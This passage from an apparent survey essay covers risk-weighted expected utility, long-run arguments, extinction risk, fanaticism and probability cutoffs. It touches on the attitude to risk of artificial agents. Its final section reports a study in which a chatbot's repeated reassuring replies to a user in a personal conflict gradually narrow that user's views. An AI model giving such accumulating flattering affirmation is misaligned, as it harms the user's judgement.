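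Thoma limits her conclusion to small stakes, but still says that REU is no real alternative to expected utility theory. Wilkinson replies that agreement on everyday choices matters little if two theories differ on the most important ones. Nobody would dismiss the dispute between utilitarians and Kantians just because they mostly agree about ordinary conduct. This reply seems right, and it defeats Thoma's claim that REU is no real alternative, but it helps Buchak less with the everyday cases that made her theory attractive. Someone who thinks a theory of risk should mainly explain ordinary caution can still side with Thoma.

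In later work, Thoma is more open to risk aversion in rare choices. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, considers a healthy 80-year-old who can choose either 45 more months of good health for certain or an even chance of 100 more months and otherwise none. Taking the 45 months seems rational even if she values every month equally. Thoma still considers long-run arguments the strongest ones for risk neutrality, but she doubts that they apply to serious medical decisions, because people face few such decisions.

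For moral choices, a further consideration favours Thoma's original conclusion. The calculation about the donor counts only the cures that result from her own choices. But she may care about the total number of people cured in the world, which is uncertain whatever she does. This uncertainty has the same effect as a long series of later gambles. Once the total's standard deviation, a measure of spread, exceeds about 2,850 cures, someone with r(p) = p² prefers the lobbying charity even for a single donation. The worldwide total could easily be that uncertain. So whether a choice counts as high-stakes depends on how its stakes compare with all the other uncertainty about what the person values. A donation that is a major decision in her life may be tiny on that scale, though a decision about a nuclear war would not be.

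Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, revives the long-run argument using evidential decision theory, on which people should judge an option partly by what choosing it would indicate about the rest of the world. If very many people face similar moral choices and tend to reason alike, then choosing a gamble is evidence that many others are choosing it too. One choice then resembles many repetitions, and risk aversion fades even for someone who chooses only once. The argument does not extend to self-interested choices, since a self-interested person has no stake in how the others' gambles turn out. Wilkinson allows that someone who finds risk neutrality deeply implausible may treat the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory instead.

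### Whose series is it?

Software may make a decision only once for a given person, while its designers determine thousands of such decisions. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether the person or the designers should determine the software's attitude to risk. She imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

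Suppose a designer must set the policy for a hundred such incidents. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. This has the same structure as Samuelson's bet, since each gamble saves either two more people than the safe choice or one fewer. Nobody is being inconsistent, because the coordinator who chooses cautiously faces only one incident, while the designer who takes the gamble faces a hundred.

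Thoma observes that designers usually build systems to maximise the expected value of some measure of success, which makes the systems risk-neutral. This suits the designer's point of view, but few people acknowledge that it means favouring that view over the user's. If a system ought to act as its user would, it should sometimes be risk-averse, and users might need a way to set its attitude to risk. One argument for this is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so companies and governments should not impose one attitude on everyone. An argument against it is that designers really are choosing a policy for many cases at once, and a cautious policy would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall.

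The strength of that last point depends on the numbers, as it did for the donor. Thoma also mentions a version in which the chance of saving three people at the second accident is only 34%. The gamble still has the higher expected value, at 1.02 lives, but over a hundred incidents it would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy. It would take roughly 27,000 incidents to reduce that chance to 1%.

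The calculation also requires the incidents to be independent. Thoma stipulates this, but it is doubtful for machines running the same software. In her other main example, a self-driving car must decide whether to swerve away from a stumbling pedestrian into a lane where another car may be approaching. If the software underestimates the speed of approaching cars, every car in the fleet will make the same error, and the harm will grow as the choice is repeated.

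Even where the risks average out for the designer, they may not average out for the people affected. In her work on health policy, Thoma compares a treatment that gives each patient two extra years of full health with one that gives an even chance of five years or none. Across 10,000 patients, the second is virtually certain to produce more healthy years in total, yet every patient might prefer the first. She argues that health matters because it is good for individuals, so a planner who cites the total still has to justify imposing a gamble that each patient would refuse.

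## Extinction risk, longtermism and tiny probabilities

In the abstract of "Time for Caution", Thoma does not mention extinction, tiny probabilities or longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or at least very much, when we evaluate what we do now. Other authors drew most of the implications below. A longtermist has to consider a very large number of choices together, so it matters a great deal whether caution becomes weaker or stronger as the number of choices increases.

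### Why a long view can favour taking risks

In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson argues that a government planner who takes the long view should accept some policies that look too risky one at a time. His planner faces 50/50 gambles that either lower people's total wellbeing by 1 unit or raise it by 2, the same odds as Samuelson's bet. With r(p) = p², she refuses one gamble but accepts three, as Samuelson's colleague would.

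The argument doesn't depend on Buchak's theory. Stefánsson finds the same pattern in a planner who maximises expected value but is loss-averse, counting a loss as worse than an equal gain is good. If she weights net losses three times as heavily as gains, one gamble is worth −0.5, two are worth 0, and three are worth +0.75.

Among other conditions, the gambles must be independent enough, because three that all win or lose together have an REU of −0.75. Stefánsson thinks that lifting Covid-19 restrictions in preschools and in high schools would be too closely linked, while raising the top tax rate and legalising recreational drugs probably would not be. Even those reforms could be linked if the planner learned something general about how people respond to incentives from the failure of one.

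The planner must also be resolute, since a sophisticated planner who knew which gamble would be the last would refuse them all. Stefánsson has argued elsewhere that acting against one's present preferences is irrational, but he sees nothing irrational in laws that remove the temptation. Legislators in many countries have bound themselves this way by giving up control of the central bank's interest rate.

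The losses must also stay small compared with the long-run gains. In the 1990s Sweden allowed private providers to open state-funded schools. According to Stefánsson, most experts now think this did more harm than good, but the reform created a lobby with the money and motive to defend it. If the reform harms each new generation of pupils, the loss is no longer small.

He has another argument, which develops Thoma and Weisberg's point about the risks a person faces whatever she does, and doesn't require the planner to make any commitment. In his example, the most likely total wellbeing in the future is 100, but it could be as low as −5 or as high as 205. Adding one gamble raises the REU of this future from 62.03 to 62.27, so she accepts it. If she were certain of a total of 100, the same gamble would lower the REU to 99.75, and she would refuse.

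Her REU is again the expected value of the lower of two draws. When the draws are far apart, a small gamble cannot change which one is lower, so she values it at its full expected gain of 0.5. Stefánsson's model has only five possible totals, so the two draws are often equal. A smoother distribution would make her even less cautious.

### Why extinction is different

Neither argument works if losing can end the series. Stefánsson imagines offering the planner a 50/50 gamble between gaining 2 units and "extinction", which here means that she can take no more gambles. She may accept if she looks only two gambles ahead, because she has little to lose, but she will refuse if she expects another hundred favourable gambles. With r(p) = p², those hundred gambles are worth about 41.6 to her, and taking the extinction gamble first would reduce that to about 10.9. So looking further ahead makes her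 more willing to risk losses she can recover from, but less willing to risk extinction.

The following example does not come from any of these authors. A society starts with a total value of 1 and can repeat a process that multiplies this value by 1.02, but each round has a 1% chance of destroying everything and leaving a value of 0.

| Rounds | Chance of survival | Expected value | REU, r(p) = p² |
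|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 | 0.9997 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 17,000 | 0.74 |

Repeating Samuelson's bet made it acceptable to someone who would refuse it once. Here, repetition makes the risk-averse society more strongly opposed, because a single loss wipes out every earlier gain and later wins cannot make up for it. An expected value maximiser would still accept all thousand rounds, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving them.

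The example's growth of 2% per round is just below the roughly 2.03% that the risk-averse society needs to accept the gamble. An expected value maximiser needs about 1.01%. These thresholds don't depend on the number of rounds, because the REU of n rounds is (0.99² × 1.02)ⁿ, so repetition only strengthens the preference for or against a single round. With 3% growth, the risk-averse society would accept one round and be even keener on a hundred. Risk aversion therefore makes a lasting difference here, but it doesn't forbid every gamble with extinction.

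People can also easily confuse the risk in one period with the total risk, and so greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every century, forever, and every century it survives is equally good. On average, it would survive 99 more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to 100, a gain of one century. Someone who valued this at 1% of a billion-year future would put the gain at 100,000 centuries. That figure is right only if the risk almost vanishes after this century. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk of about 1 in 14 million per century.

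### Could caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a risk-averse person may have reason to hasten extinction rather than prevent it. Survival is also risky, since the future could turn out to be terrible.

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can support a charity that lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, support one that works towards a painless end for humanity and raises that chance by the same amount, or do nothing. The table gives his four possible futures, with value measured in years of extremely happy human life. The last column adds the weight each future gets under REU with r(p) = p^1.5.

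| Future | Value | Probability if she does nothing | Weight under REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

Donating to prevent extinction makes both the happy and the miserable future slightly more likely. The happy one is a hundred times as probable, so the donation raises expected value by about a billion happy years. But REU gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should prefer to hasten extinction. This is true even if she is not unusually risk-averse. A birdwatcher with the same risk function would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species, and otherwise none, as much as a guarantee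 of seeing about 35.

Thoma's long-run argument doesn't let the donor avoid this conclusion. The donation is tiny compared with all the uncertainty about the future, but unlike the trachoma donor's gamble, it isn't independent of that uncertainty, because it changes the chances of the best and worst futures.

Pettigrew tries other numbers. For this risk function, the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to the values assigned to the outcomes. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future three times as good, the donor with r(p) = p^1.5 would switch to preventing extinction. With r(p) = p^1.6, the happy future would have to be about nine times as good for the donor to switch.

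The weakest point seems to be the assumption that a long happy future is very improbable. The donor's risk function gives almost no weight to a 1 in 100,000 chance of something good. If the happy future instead had a 10% chance and the miserable one a 0.1% chance, which keeps the ratio at a hundred to one, r(p) = p^1.5 and r(p) = p² would both favour preventing extinction. Reversing this would take an exponent of about 3. The donor's choice therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate with much confidence.

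So far the argument only concerns risk-averse donors, but Pettigrew thinks it may extend to everyone. Buchak has proposed that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew finds this too strict, but agrees that cautious people should get extra weight when a choice could harm a group. In his example, eight climbers are roped together on a dangerous mountain, and three would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, even though the other five would go on. Many people are risk-averse, and he expects this to remain true, so even a risk-neutral donor might have to choose cautiously on behalf of future generations.

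In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) denies that respect for people's attitudes leads to this conclusion. Suppose two people each have a wellbeing of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total wellbeing would certainly rise from 10 to 11, so someone who cares only about the total will flip the coin, however risk-averse they are. But with r(p) = p², the flip is worth 2.75 to each person, so both would rather keep their 5.

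Pettigrew's method combines people's risk functions into one and applies it to total wellbeing, so it recommends the flip that neither person wants. He replies that any plausible theory that values outcomes by their total wellbeing would do the same. Mogensen accepts this, but points out that a principle that overrides everyone's wishes can hardly be justified by respect for their attitudes to risk.

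We could instead evaluate each person's prospects by that person's own attitude to risk and then add up the results. This conflicts with caring only about the total, as Pettigrew's longtermist does. And when a choice affects who will exist, it is unclear what a gamble is worth to someone who may never be born. Mogensen considers repairing this by assessing people's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists. In an example due to Timothy L. Williamson, this method lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.55 merely because one more person might exist, with a life worth living.

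Mogensen's objection seems strong against extending the argument to everyone, but it doesn't affect the argument about risk-averse donors. Those donors could reject Pettigrew's probabilities, or deny that moral choices should depend on one's own attitude to risk. Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept the conclusion or treat it as a reason to give up the longtermist's view of value.

### Fanaticism

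The expected value maximiser in the extinction example accepts a 1 in 23,000 chance of survival because the prize is so large. Fanaticism is the more extreme view that a tiny probability of a large enough good beats any certain modest good.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, describes a donor who has $2,000. She can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. If we add up value across lives without limit, the research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

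Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This gives us a reason to distrust the intuition, but we would still need a separate reason to accept fanaticism.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a better reason. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond that night.

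To avoid this result, we must either reject some trade in the series, however much it would increase the prize, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Transitivity means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that reject such a trade "timid".

REU doesn't avoid this problem. With r(p) = p², each trade multiplies the value of the ticket by 0.999² × 10, or about 9.98, so a risk-averse person makes all 50,000 trades. The society in the extinction example refused only because its prize grew by just 2% a round.

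Timid theories usually put an upper limit on value, so the importance of what we do can depend on things we cannot affect. If wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, value may already be close to its limit, in which case greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Wilkinson argues similarly that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this argument against more recent objections.

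Fanaticism also has serious problems. According to Beckstead and Thomas, it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. It also conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is clearly better than another. Much of the case for fanaticism consists of objections to the alternatives, and someone could reasonably find all the views, including fanaticism, equally hard to believe.

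### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Ignoring any probability below some cutoff is an obvious way to avoid fanaticism, but it has the same problem as a precautionary threshold, because risks that each fall below the cutoff can add up to a large one. A planner who ignores any chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000 can approve 10,000 acts with a risk of 1 in 20,000 each, although together they carry a 39% chance of disaster.

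Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff can also discourage people from protecting against extinction. In Pettigrew's model, one donation lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is small enough for every donor to ignore, even though 500 such donations would halve the 1% risk.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how people should decide should not include a probability cutoff below which risks are ignored. Either the cutoff tells people to ignore risks they should not ignore, such as the certain death of a person, or people with ordinary limits on their time and information cannot use it. For example, a pollutant that gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying will almost certainly kill someone, but a planner would ignore it if she applied her cutoff to each person's risk, which is far below it. She could avoid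 this mistake by adding up every risk before applying the cutoff, but she would rarely know enough to do that.

The risk researchers Aven and Seif have defended the de minimis principle as a useful way of handling risk in practice, a reply that Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) discuss in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* They may be right that it is useful, since nobody can investigate every remote possibility. But an opponent of fanaticism needs the stronger claim that the ignored risks are unimportant, which doesn't follow from a rule for saving time and attention.

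Beckstead and Thomas add that the effect of a cutoff can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible cutoff, but if we divide those years into the countless slightly different ways they could go, the probability of each may fall below it. They suggest ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. This stops the result from depending on how finely outcomes are described, but a planner who applied the rule to one act at a time would still approve the 10,000 acts.

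Another proposal lets people ignore possibilities that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are sufficiently improbable. Smith defends this theory in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and responds to three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson. Abnormality does not obviously add up the way probability does, so it is unclear how the theory would handle thousands of abnormal disasters when at least one is likely to happen.

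### Precaution applied to AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate artificial intelligence because it might cause human extinction, even if scientists disagree about the probability. They acknowledge that the principle's exact meaning in international law is unclear. Critics such as John McGinnis object that regulation would give up assured benefits to prevent a speculative harm. A duty to prevent only catastrophes could also overlook damage that builds up gradually. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that developers can miss such damage if they check a chatbot's answers one at a time. Each reassuring reply to a user in a personal conflict may be acceptable, but months of them make it harder for the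 user to consider other views. They want developers to test whole histories of use, much as Thoma wants to apply precaution to a whole series of choices. In their examples, however, the harm accumulates rather than the probability of a disaster, and they present the process as a hypothesis that still needs testing.
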